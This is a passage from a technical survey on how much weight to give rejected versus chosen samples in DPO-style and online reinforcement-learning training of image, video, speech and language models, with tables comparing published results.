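| SD 1.5, HPS v2 | 0.2697 | 0.2838 | 0.2743 | 0.2827 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReward | −0.05 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, HPS v2 | 0.2900 | 0.2883 | 0.2927 | 0.2938 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Ovis-U1, HPS v2 | 0.2986 | – | 0.2997 | 0.3082 |
| Ovis-U1, DPG-Bench | 83.72 | – | 83.78 | 84.84 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward | 0.99 | – | −0.78 | 1.11 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | – | 0.23 | 0.71 |

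SDPO beat Diffusion-DPO in every row, but on SD 1.5 it did slightly worse than supervised training on the chosen images alone. The SD 1.5 run set μ to 0.9, which gives the rejected images little weight whenever the two errors overlap strongly, so SDPO may have improved on Diffusion-DPO mostly by moving closer to supervised training. SDXL is a better test of what rejected images add, because supervised training made that model worse while both preference methods improved it. SDPO improved SDXL slightly more than Diffusion-DPO did. SDPO also improved Ovis-U1's image editing, from 4.01 to 4.11 on one benchmark and from 6.43 to 6.60 on another.

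FLUX.1-dev collapsed under ordinary Diffusion-DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁷ it hardly changed, with an ImageReward of 0.99 and a GenEval score of 0.66. A learning rate between these might have improved the model without SDPO, so the comparison is stronger evidence that SDPO tolerates a high learning rate than that SDPO is necessary.

On SD 1.5, reducing the rejected weight by a constant factor λ produced roughly two thirds of the gain from adjusting λ at each step. HPS v2 rose from 0.2743 to 0.2803 with the constant factor and to 0.2827 with the adaptive one. PickScore, which also predicts human preferences, was 0.2131 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO, 0.2158 with the constant factor and 0.2174 with the adaptive one.

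With SDPO, the model's denoising errors on both the chosen and the rejected images fell during training, and it learned to denoise the chosen ones best. So making rejected images harder to denoise doesn't seem to be necessary.

### How much the safety setting does

Fu and colleagues used μ = 0.9 with Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5, 0.6 on SDXL and 0.99 on FLUX.1-dev. For DSPO, a related loss that already shifts weight towards the chosen sample as training proceeds, 0.2 was enough on SD 1.5. Scores changed gradually as μ moved away from its best values. Fu and colleagues suggest raising μ if the error on chosen samples drifts upwards, and lowering it a little if that error is stable but the margin stops improving.

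On FLUX.1-dev, μ = 0.99 gave a typical λ of about 0.1. Without the factor 1 − μ, which is 0.01, λ would have been about 10, and the cap would have reduced it to 1. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary Diffusion-DPO, which collapsed. At typical steps in that run, the safety setting μ therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the overlap formula mostly varied a weight that was already small.

The rule is also only first-order, so if the loss curves sharply, a large step can raise the chosen error even though a small enough one would lower it. Estimates of how well the output errors represent the full gradients can be noisy or biased. All the scores come from automatic evaluators, which may miss artefacts that people would notice.

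### Replacing the sigmoid

Linear-DPO changes how strongly each pair counts and leaves the rejected weight at 1. Li and colleagues start from the size of β, which the loss multiplies by the number of noise steps, usually 1,000. The resulting coefficient on the errors can be around 2,500, compared with about 0.1 for text. If the chosen error worsens by 0.001 more than the rejected error, the sigmoid factor that weights the pair is σ(2.5), or 0.92. If the rejected error worsens by 0.001 more instead, the factor is 0.08. The same pair can therefore count heavily in one training step and hardly at all in the next, depending on the random noise.

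The large multiplier also scales the whole gradient, which, Li and colleagues argue, is why earlier methods needed learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸. They remove it from outside the sigmoid and replace the sigmoid itself with a straight line:

weight = 0.2·β(D⁺ − D⁻) + 0.5, kept between 0.01 and 1

Here β includes the number of noise steps. The minimum of 0.01 ensures that pairs the model already separates well still have a small effect on training. The reference model also moves 0.5% of the way towards the current model at each training step, so that earlier progress doesn't keep reducing the weight.

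The straight line alone can't explain the calmer training. At β = 2,500, the two differences of 0.001 would give weights of 1 and 0.01, a wider gap than with the sigmoid. But the tuned method uses β = 500 for the larger models and 250 for SD 1.5, where the weights would be 0.55 and 0.45. The smaller β is probably the main reason training is calmer, while the minimum weight and the moving reference keep training going.

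The table shows results on the test prompts of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset Fu and colleagues also used for training. SD3-Medium is a flow model.

| Model and measure | Original | Supervised | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.2075 | 0.2137 | 0.2119 | 0.2177 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReward | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.2229 | 0.2171 | 0.2271 | 0.2283 |
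| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| SD3-Medium, PickScore | 0.2211 | 0.2196 | 0.2227 | 0.2234 |
| SD3-Medium, ImageReward | 0.96 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

Linear-DPO improves SD 1.5 by a large margin and clearly beats supervised training there too. Its lead on the newer models is smaller. Li and colleagues tuned β for each model and picked the best checkpoint of their own method, but used other methods' published weights where these existed, which favours Linear-DPO. On SD3-Medium, its images beat Diffusion-DPO's on 64% of prompts when scored by HPSv3, a newer preference model, but on only 50% when scored by CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

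The moving reference has to move slowly. Updating it by 1% or 10% per step gave worse results than keeping it fixed. Setting the minimum weight too high also made results worse. This fits the problem with squared error, because a weight that never falls to zero keeps raising the error on rejected samples.

The quality of the data made at least as much difference as the loss. When Li and colleagues trained SD3-Medium on Pick-a-Pic, whose images come mostly from older and weaker models, the HPSv3 score fell from 12.18 to 11.35 with supervised training, 11.59 with Diffusion-DPO and 11.84 with Linear-DPO. On better images, supervised training still lowered the score, to 11.99, but both preference methods raised it. Supervised training teaches a strong model to match the quality of the chosen images, while preference training can also teach it what makes them better than the rejected ones.

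### Protecting real video

In *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) train a text-to-video model with real clips as chosen samples. They make each rejected sample by adding noise to the chosen clip and letting the current model remove it over several steps, so the result contains the model's own mistakes. They then train only on the stretch of frames where the reconstruction is worst.

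Because the chosen clip is real, damage to it is a clear sign of trouble. The loss adds a penalty when the model denoises it worse than the reference does:

−log σ( −(β/2)[D⁺ − D⁻ + λ·max(0, D⁺)] )

This is DPO-Positive's penalty with denoising error in place of log-probability, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The signs in the published formulas conflict and, taken literally, would reward the wrong sample, so the version above follows the description of what the loss should do. When D⁺ is positive, the rejected weight drops to 1/(1 + λ). Liu and colleagues report a regularisation setting of 0.1. If that is λ, the rejected weight drops only to 0.91, a much smaller correction than in the text experiments with DPO-Positive.

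On prompts that test motion, a detector's authenticity score rose from 0.804 for the original model to 0.876, compared with 0.830 for DPO using real clips as chosen samples and newly generated videos as rejected ones. A measure of smooth motion rose from 0.974 to 0.989, compared with 0.973 for that version of DPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the rejected samples and the choice of frames also differed.

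The penalty helped less with images. Fu and colleagues tried DPO-Positive on SD 1.5 and got an HPS v2 score of 0.2780, which is higher than ordinary Diffusion-DPO's but lower than the 0.2803 they got from a constant reduction in the rejected weight. One reason may be that the penalty depends on D⁺ at a single random noise level, which is a poor guide to whether the model has become worse at denoising the image overall.

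### Replaying good speech

The clearest collapse occurred in a speech model that *EMPDPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained to emphasise particular words. After supervised training, the researchers generated several versions of each sentence and used an emphasis detector to choose the best and worst, which gave them 5,171 pairs in six languages. When they trained with the DPO loss alone, the errors on both the chosen and rejected speech exploded after about 2,000 steps, and the final model could no longer produce intelligible speech.

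They fixed this by adding ordinary denoising training on good speech, which they call replay:

total loss = replay loss + 0.1 × DPO loss

The replayed speech was either the chosen samples or the real recordings from supervised training. Each run lasted 10,000 steps.

| Training | Gain in emphasis | Loudness | Predicted speech quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.069 | −19.7 | 4.42 |
| Supervised, 10,000 more steps | 0.069 | −19.7 | 4.41 |
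| DPO, chosen samples replayed | 0.136 | −14.0 | 3.74 |
| DPO, real speech replayed | 0.136 | −19.6 | 4.34 |

Both kinds of replay kept training stable and doubled the effect on emphasis, but replaying the chosen samples made the speech 5.7 decibels louder and lowered its quality. Replaying real recordings avoided both problems, perhaps because they lack the quirks of samples that the model generated and a detector selected. Native listeners rated the emphasis of the version trained with real recordings at 3.56 out of 5, against 3.15 after supervised training, with almost no change in naturalness.

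At β = 0.1 and with the sigmoid at 0.5, the DPO part of this loss starts with a coefficient of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 on each error, compared with 1 for replay, if both parts measure error in the same way. DPO can still change the model, because replay has little effect while the model fits the replayed speech. Replay has a strong effect only when the model starts to get worse at denoising that speech.

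### Which failures are specific to denoising

As in text, the basic failure is that the model's fit to both the chosen and rejected samples can get worse while the loss improves. The speech model's collapse resembles the unreadable text that language models produced when the weight on rejected samples was too high. Weakening the push away from rejected samples helps here too, as does keeping the fit to chosen samples from getting worse.

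A language model's probabilities always add up to one, so when a chosen response becomes less likely, other responses become more likely, and these may be just as good. A denoising model has no such constraint. Its error on a chosen image can rise because its predictions have shifted towards a different good image, or because they no longer correspond to any sensible image. A developer can't tell from a small rise in the error which of these has happened.

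Noise also makes overlap between the chosen and rejected samples harder to avoid. Text responses share a context only until their first different token, and careful selection can find pairs that differ sharply. But when the noise is strong, any two images for the same prompt become nearly identical inputs, however different they look when clean. Generation starts from these noisy inputs, so a bad prediction there affects every later step.

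## Weighting good and bad samples in online reinforcement learning

In several studies of online reinforcement learning, models did well when each bad sample counted five or ten times as much as a good one, and sometimes when they learned from bad samples alone. These results seem to contradict those from DPO, where a rejected weight slightly below 1 is usually safe and one above 1 is risky.

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data. It answers each prompt several times, a program or a judge model scores the answers, and the developer trains the model on the scored answers for one or more steps. The updated model then writes new answers, which replace the old ones.

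### How these weights differ from DPO's

Apart from a scaling factor, one training step changes the parameters by

w⁺ · (sum of ∇log π over good samples) − w⁻ · (sum of ∇log π over bad samples)

The ratio w⁻/w⁺ corresponds to the rejected weight b/a. But the samples don't come in pairs, and one group of answers may contain seven good samples and one bad one. So there is no margin, and no factor σ(−margin) that shrinks as the margin grows.

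Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) work out the resulting weights in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. If a share p of the answers is correct, each correct answer gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one gets √(p/(1 − p)). With seven correct answers out of eight, these weights are 0.38 and 2.65, so the single mistake counts as much as all seven correct answers together. GRPO therefore penalises a rare mistake heavily even when correct and incorrect answers are nominally weighted equally.

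### Learning from mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. One run only raised the probability of correct answers, and another only lowered the probability of incorrect ones. A third did both, with a weight of w⁺ = 0.1 on correct answers and w⁻ = 1 on incorrect ones.

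They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model with 4 correct answers out of 256 has a Pass@1 of only 1.6% on that problem, but a Pass@64 of 69%. Pass@1 rewards a model for being right most of the time, while a high k rewards it for keeping a correct answer somewhere in its range.

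| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, w⁺ = 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Training on incorrect samples alone produced nearly all of the gain in Pass@1 on MATH and did not lower accuracy at 256 attempts. Training on correct samples alone also raised Pass@1, but on MATH it fell behind the untrained model at just four attempts, with 81.6 against 83.7. Entropy, which measures the spread of the model's predictions, dropped quickly in the run on correct samples and stayed close to its original level in the run on incorrect samples.

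The evidence for the mixture is weaker. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the mixture beat training on incorrect samples alone by one problem at Pass@256. On AMC23, another competition, it trailed by one problem out of 40. Zhu and colleagues report only one value of w⁺ between 0 and 1, and no run of the same simple loss with equal weights. GRPO and PPO are imperfect substitutes for that run because they also had a KL penalty, which the runs on only correct or only incorrect samples lacked.

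The ten-to-one ratio also overstates the imbalance. This loss uses raw rewards of +1 and −1, so if 90% of the training answers are correct, the correct answers have a total weight of 0.09 and the incorrect ones 0.10.

Learning from mistakes alone has limits. When Zhu and colleagues continued this training for hundreds of steps, performance declined noticeably, which did not happen with the mixture of right and wrong answers. They also tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. The untrained model could solve almost every MATH problem within 256 attempts, so probability taken from wrong answers could move to correct ones.

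### Why the ratio may matter less than it seems

The probabilities of all correct answers and all incorrect answers add up to one. Raising the first total is therefore the same as lowering the second:

∇P(correct) = −∇P(incorrect)

If the current model generates the samples, training only on correct ones, by raising their probability, follows ∇P(correct) on average. Training only on incorrect ones, by lowering their probability, follows −∇P(incorrect), which is the same gradient because the two probabilities sum to 1. A mix with weights w⁺ on correct samples and w⁻ on incorrect ones therefore follows (w⁺ + w⁻)∇P(correct) on average, so the weights change the size of the average step but not its direction.

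Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the expected on-policy gradient unchanged, a standard result that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) restates. For example, subtracting 1 turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 0 and −1, so training only on good samples has the same expected on-policy gradient as training only on bad ones.

So the differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must come from the details of training, such as having only eight samples per problem and making several updates before drawing new ones. If the model already solves a problem every time, training on incorrect samples makes no update for that problem. Training on correct samples still raises the probability of the eight sampled answers and lowers that of other correct answers. These changes cancel over many draws, but each draw makes its own answers more likely to appear in the next. This could explain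 the fall in entropy, although Zhu and colleagues did not test sampling noise separately.

When w⁺ and w⁻ are applied on top of GRPO's scaling, their ratio also affects how much each prompt counts. With right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt's average step is multiplied by w⁺(1 − p) + w⁻p, where p is the fraction of its answers that are correct. At w⁺ = 1 and w⁻ = 5, this factor is 1.4 for a prompt with 10% correct answers and 4.6 for one with 90%.

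### A sweep on medical questions

Medical consultations have no single correct answer, so *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as good if it scored at least the average of its group. The paper trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese medical questions with four answers per prompt. RJUA is a set of urology cases, and CMD covers five other departments. The table gives Rouge-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Where two settings have the same ratio, the table shows both.

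| w⁺ | w⁻ | Rouge-L, RJUA | Rouge-L, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.299 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.335 | 0.187 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.185 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.194 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.194 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a ratio of 1:5 is best. On RJUA both runs at that ratio did well, but the scores at other ratios are uneven. Rouge-L drops to 0.263 at 1:20 and then returns to 0.327 with bad samples alone. The two runs at 5:1 differ by 0.028, and the score for equal weights is 0.301 in one of their tables and 0.312 in another. The 1:5 runs beat equal weights by 0.025 to 0.036, which is about as large as these inconsistencies. On CMD, 1:5 wasn't the best ratio.

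It is safer to conclude that scores were generally higher when bad samples had at least as much weight as good ones, though even this depends on the measure. When a language model judged the CMD answers, training on good samples alone scored 0.783, compared with 0.649 for GRPO and 0.544 for training on bad samples alone. Zeng and colleagues don't give the judge's scores for the other ratios. Rouge-L was part of the reward during training, so a high Rouge-L test score partly shows that the model learned to match the references' wording.

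Heavy weights on bad samples made training less stable. The run with w⁺ = 1 and w⁻ = 5 reached the highest reward in its series but fluctuated widely late in training. Entropy grew uncontrollably with w⁺ = 0.2 and w⁻ = 1, the setting with the best Rouge-L on RJUA. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on bad samples alone scored only 0.246, compared with 0.323 for GRPO and 0.336 for a mixture with w⁺ = 0.1, so a small weight on good samples seems to protect against poor results.

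EAPO adjusts w⁺ during training. It multiplies a starting value of 0.2 by the current entropy divided by the initial entropy, so good samples count less when the model's answers become too uniform and more when they become too random. On RJUA it scored 0.330, slightly below the best fixed setting, but the starting value mattered less. Scores varied by 0.011 across three starting values, compared with 0.074 for fixed weights. EAPO did not have this advantage on CMD.

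### A diffusion language model that needed balance

Equal weights worked best for Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, who trained LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In their method every sample has both a positive and a negative weight. The positive weight grows exponentially with the sample's reward relative to its group, and the negative weight shrinks exponentially. Each set of weights adds up to one, and the net push on a sample is

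λ · (positive weight) − (1 − λ) · (negative weight)

The middle columns below show a worked example with six answers, one with a reward of 1 and five with a reward of 0. The last column gives accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles.

| λ | Push on the good answer | Push on each bad answer | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.100 | −0.060 | 11.77% |
| 0.5 | +0.142 | −0.028 | 25.63% |
| 0.6 | +0.184 | +0.003 | 14.11% |

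In the example, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 removes the penalty on bad answers. Tang and colleagues explain this using the case where all answers have the same reward. At λ = 0.5, the two weights cancel and the model learns nothing. With a higher λ, training reinforces every answer even if all are bad, and with a lower λ it suppresses every answer even if all are good. DPO has the same problem when the chosen and rejected samples are identical but their weights differ.

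A uniform push would average out to zero if every update used fresh samples, but Tang and colleagues made 12 updates on each batch, so it could do damage. The experiment covers one task and only the earlier part of training, since the full method later reached 76.4% on Sudoku. It is good evidence that this loss needs balance, but we can infer little from it about a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in a loss without the overlapping weights.

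Removing the negative term from *wd1* lowered accuracy from 25.2% to 6.7% on Sudoku and from 80.8% to 65.7% on grade-school mathematics, where the untrained model scored 76.7%. The positive term in *wd1* also raises the probability of bad answers, so training with it alone differs from Zhu and colleagues' training on correct samples.

### Correct answers can lose likelihood here too

Likelihood displacement can still occur when a model trains on its own samples. Deng and colleagues tested this on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they had the model write eight answers, made a single GRPO update, measured the log-probability of the correct answers and then restored the original model.

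On many questions the correct answers gained very little likelihood, and for DeepSeek-1.5B a significant share lost likelihood. When Deng and colleagues ignored the incorrect answers, the gains were much larger, often several times as large. On some questions, though, the correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained more with the penalty on incorrect answers than without it.

The smallest gains occurred when an incorrect answer was nearly right. In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. The incorrect answer lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 out of the final set, so it counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token of that answer, including the correct steps it shares with correct answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that use search tools, finds that incorrect answers do more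 harm if they resemble correct ones or if the model assigns them low probability.

Yet ignoring incorrect answers did not produce a better model than GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.10 before training, 39.84 after training on correct answers alone and 41.14 after GRPO. The last two scores are close, and one benchmark has only 30 problems, but a larger rise in the correct answers' likelihood did not guarantee higher accuracy.

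Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty only on the tokens that most lower the correct answers' likelihood. This raised the average score to 41.94. On a 3-billion-parameter model the gain was larger, from 33.88 to 36.30, but all of it came from solving five more problems on a 40-problem test. As with *GAW-PO*, the approach makes sense, but the improvement in final scores is modest.

### Fixed and freshly drawn bad samples

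Online reinforcement learning may differ from DPO mainly in what happens after the model stops making a mistake. A wrong answer with a probability of 40% appears about three times in a group of eight attempts. Once training has cut its probability to 0.4%, it appears in about one group in 31, so training rarely penalises it. In a fixed dataset, the same rejected sample returns every epoch, however unlikely it has become, and pushing down unlikely samples causes the strongest squeezing.

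GRPO and PPO also limit how far one batch can move the model. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, they stop penalising a token once its probability has fallen 20% below what it was when the model generated it. DPO has no such limit. It only scales the gradient by σ(−margin), which shrinks slowly as the margin grows.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analyse fixed samples mathematically. They prove that repeated penalties keep making a bad sample less likely without making the next push weaker, if the model's outputs can be adjusted directly. With fixed good and bad samples and no sigmoid, the model overshoots the good samples, as in the earlier pixel example, and settles at

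m⁺ + [ρ/(1 − ρ)](m⁺ − m⁻)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the distributions of the good and bad samples and ρ is the total weight of the bad side divided by that of the good side. If the good samples are 60% A and 40% B, and the bad ones are 20% A and 80% B, then ρ = 0.25 leads to 73% A. At ρ = 0.5 the formula gives 100% A, which the model can approach but never reach, so training never settles. At ρ of 1 or more there is no stable solution for any data in which the good and bad samples differ. With freshly drawn samples, by contrast, the ratio does not change the average direction at all.

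Their experiment on fixed data used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect solutions. DPO ended with a Pass@8 of 8.5%, and only 66% of its answers were valid expressions. Training on good samples alone reached 14.0%, giving bad samples a constant reduced weight reached 14.2%, and reducing a bad sample's weight as it becomes unlikely reached 15.7%. These last three figures are the best results from small searches with two random seeds, so their order is uncertain, but it is much clearer that DPO did worse than all three.

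Other work on training with old samples also gives more weight to good ones. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) lowers the baseline, which increases the weight on good samples and reduces the weight on bad ones. When half the answers are correct, the formula in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) implies that lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.6 for good samples and 0.4 for bad ones, a ratio w⁻/w⁺ of 0.67. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that lowering the baseline amounts to adding some imitation of the model that wrote the samples, much as a rejected weight below 1 adds imitation of a DPO dataset. In a test with out-of-date samples, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics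 benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO, although GRPO scored higher on the three competition sets.

The experiments show that a model can learn from bad samples alone when it keeps drawing new ones, and that standard DPO can fail badly on a fixed collection. Redrawing samples may explain why the best weights differ, but this is only an inference, because none of these studies trained the same model on the same task with both fixed and redrawn samples across a range of weights. The online studies also differ from most DPO work in other ways: a program can often check the answers, the models already solve many of the problems, and GRPO rescales the contributions of good and bad samples.

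Many DPO datasets fall between the two cases. The starting model generates both samples in each pair, so they are on-policy at the first step, but they stay fixed while the model changes. If a heavy weight is safe because the samples are on-policy, it should become less safe during training, and drawing new pairs more often should make it safer again.

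## Gains on hard cases and losses on easy ones

A heavy weight on rejected samples could help a model on problems it usually gets wrong and hurt it on problems it usually gets right. If the gains and losses were of similar size, they would roughly cancel out in an average score.

"Hard" can describe a pair or a prompt. A pair is hard if its chosen and rejected samples are close, or if the model ranks them the wrong way round. A prompt is hard if the model seldom answers it well. A pair's difficulty often doesn't match its prompt's. For example, "What is 7 × 8?" is an easy prompt, but two correct answers that differ only in wording make a hard pair. A request for a difficult proof is a hard prompt, but the pair is easy if the chosen sample is a correct proof and the rejected one is nonsense.

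### What the loss does with a hard pair

Standard DPO already gives more weight to some hard pairs. A pair with a margin of −2 gets a weight σ(−margin) of 0.88, while one with a margin of +2 gets 0.12, so the first counts about seven times as much.

This emphasis depends on how far training has shifted the log-probability gap between the two samples, not on whether the model currently ranks them correctly. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 50 higher for the rejected sample than for the chosen one. At β = 0.1, training has closed only 20 of that 50 when the margin reaches 2. The factor has dropped to 0.12, although the model still favours the rejected sample by 30.

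Pairs with similar text also tend to have a large gradient overlap, which lowers the rejected weight at which the chosen sample's log-probability starts to fall. The next table compares two pairs whose gradients all have length 1. The close pair has a cosine similarity of 0.95 and a margin of −2, and the distinct pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3 and a margin of +2. Each entry is the change in the chosen log-probability for a = 1, multiplied by the pair's factor.

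| Rejected weight b/a | Close pair | Distinct pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| 1 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| 1.5 | −0.37 | +0.07 |
| 2 | −0.79 | +0.05 |

With a weight of 1.5 on the rejected sample, the log-probability of the chosen sample still rises in the distinct pair, but in the close pair it falls by nearly six times that amount. The close pair keeps its large factor for longer because the gap between its two log-probabilities grows more slowly. With equal weights, the gap grows in proportion to 2(1 − ρ), which is 0.1 for the close pair and 1.4 for the distinct one. So extra rejected weight does the most harm on pairs that are hard because their samples are similar.

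### Training differently on close pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested how hard pairs affect standard DPO. They counted a pair as harder the closer its two responses were rated in UltraFeedback, where about half of the pairs differ by less than one point. They divided the dataset into three levels of difficulty and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The harder the pairs, the lower the model scored on AlpacaEval 2. With harder pairs, the loss also fell more slowly and the margins were smaller.

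The MixDPO method starts with standard DPO on the pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, in order from easy to hard. It then runs supervised fine-tuning on the chosen samples of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the data. This effectively gives rejected samples a weight of 1 in easy pairs and 0 in hard ones. MixDPO beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, with an especially large gain in AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard already improved results, and the supervised stage improved them further.

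This is good evidence that the chosen samples in hard pairs are worth keeping. It is weaker evidence that hard pairs need a different loss, because supervised training on 7,387 easy pairs might have helped just as much. The supervised stage also counteracts DPO's tendency towards overly long responses, which could explain part of the gain. MixDPO uses only rejected weights of 1 and 0, so it doesn't test whether a weight like 0.7 would suit the hard pairs.

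The rating gap also mixes several kinds of difficulty. Two responses may have nearly equal ratings because they are similar, because they are good in different ways, or because the rater made a mistake. Pang and colleagues suspect likelihood displacement, which fits the case of similar responses. Unreliable labels would lower performance too, but a smaller rejected weight wouldn't correct them and would only make the model imitate whichever response the rater put first.

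Other methods instead give hard pairs more weight. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) trains a reward model to estimate how far apart the two responses are, then amplifies the loss on close pairs and dampens it on distinct ones. *DA-DPO* (2026) scales β for each pair by its difficulty, to keep vision-language models from overfitting to easy pairs. Both methods leave the rejected weight at 1. If standard DPO already lowers the likelihood of the chosen sample in a close pair, amplifying that pair's loss makes the likelihood fall faster.

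*Omni-DPO* (2025) also gives more weight to pairs that the model fits poorly, but it adds a supervised term for difficult pairs whose chosen sample is high-quality. That term lowers the effective rejected weight on those pairs, so the model can train harder on them with less risk to the chosen sample.

### Near misses as rejected samples

In *HPS* (Hard Preference Sampling), Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) look for rejected samples that are almost as good as the chosen one. The method starts from several ranked responses to each prompt and trains the model to prefer the best one to all the others. The chance of using a particular rejected response grows exponentially with its reward. If three rejected responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and are otherwise equally likely, their chances of being used are 67%, 24% and 9%. To save computation, the method draws only one rejected response per training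 step.

The reasoning is that a model that can tell the best response from the second best will also reject the worse ones. Zou and colleagues prove that their loss needs fewer prompts than a standard ranking loss to give the same guarantee. With m prompts and n responses to each, their bound on the distance from the ideal model is of order n/√m, compared with n²/√m for the standard loss.

The method changes which rejected responses the model trains on, but not their total weight. In the loss that Zou and colleagues start from, the weights on the rejected responses add up to the weight on the chosen one, so the ratio of rejected to chosen weight is still 1.

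On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, HPS improved the average reward margin by 89% over DPO and other methods. On a second safety dataset, which the model had not trained on, the improvement was 83%. Average reward and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, were about the same as for the other methods. The loss maximises the margin, and a wider margin doesn't guarantee a better or safer answer. The similar reward scores suggest that the overall quality of the text changed little, though Zou and colleagues treat the wider margin as a sign of fewer harmful responses.

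Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, used near misses in mathematics as rejected samples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 395,000 worked solutions, sampled several solutions to each problem, and used a program to check them for six kinds of error, such as missing steps, contradictions and wrong formulas. The rejected samples were solutions that the model was confident of and that were nearly right, but had serious faults in logic or structure.

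Each solution also has a weight, which the method adjusts within each batch and applies to the whole pair:

wrongness + (1 − c) + perplexity/100

Here wrongness is a weighted average of the six error scores, and c measures the model's confidence in its final answer. If p is the probability of that answer, c = p/(1 + p), so 1 − c lies between 0.5 and 1. Perplexity usually lies between 5 and 150 in the paper's data, so the last term ranges from 0.05 to 1.5 and can outweigh the other two. A solution with a wrongness of 0.3 has a weight of 0.88 if p is 0.9 and the perplexity is 5, but 2.21 if p is 0.1 and the perplexity is 100. The formula therefore gives more weight to unlikely solutions, even though the selection step is meant to pick confident ones, and penalising unlikely outputs causes the strongest squeezing.

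Lu and colleagues report that their method gives higher accuracy than unweighted DPO on GSM8K and MATH for three families of models with about 1.5 billion parameters. The improvement was clearest on problems where solutions were numerically close to correct but logically inconsistent. The method changes both how rejected samples are chosen and how pairs are weighted, so the overall gain doesn't show which change mattered.

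These results are compatible with MixDPO's. A checker can establish that a mathematical solution is wrong even if it differs from a correct one in a single line, whereas a half-point difference in UltraFeedback ratings may mean nothing. A near miss with a reliable label can be a very informative rejected sample, but it is also the kind that most often lowers the probability of the chosen sample, as Deng and colleagues found for nearly correct answers in online training. Neither HPS nor Lu and colleagues' method lowers the rejected weight to allow for this.

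### Two prompts

The argument for weighting rejected samples heavily starts from how much room the model has to improve on each prompt. Suppose a model answers prompt A correctly 90% of the time, gives the rejected answer 5% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 5% of the time. On prompt B, it is correct 10% of the time, gives the rejected answer 60% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30% of the time.

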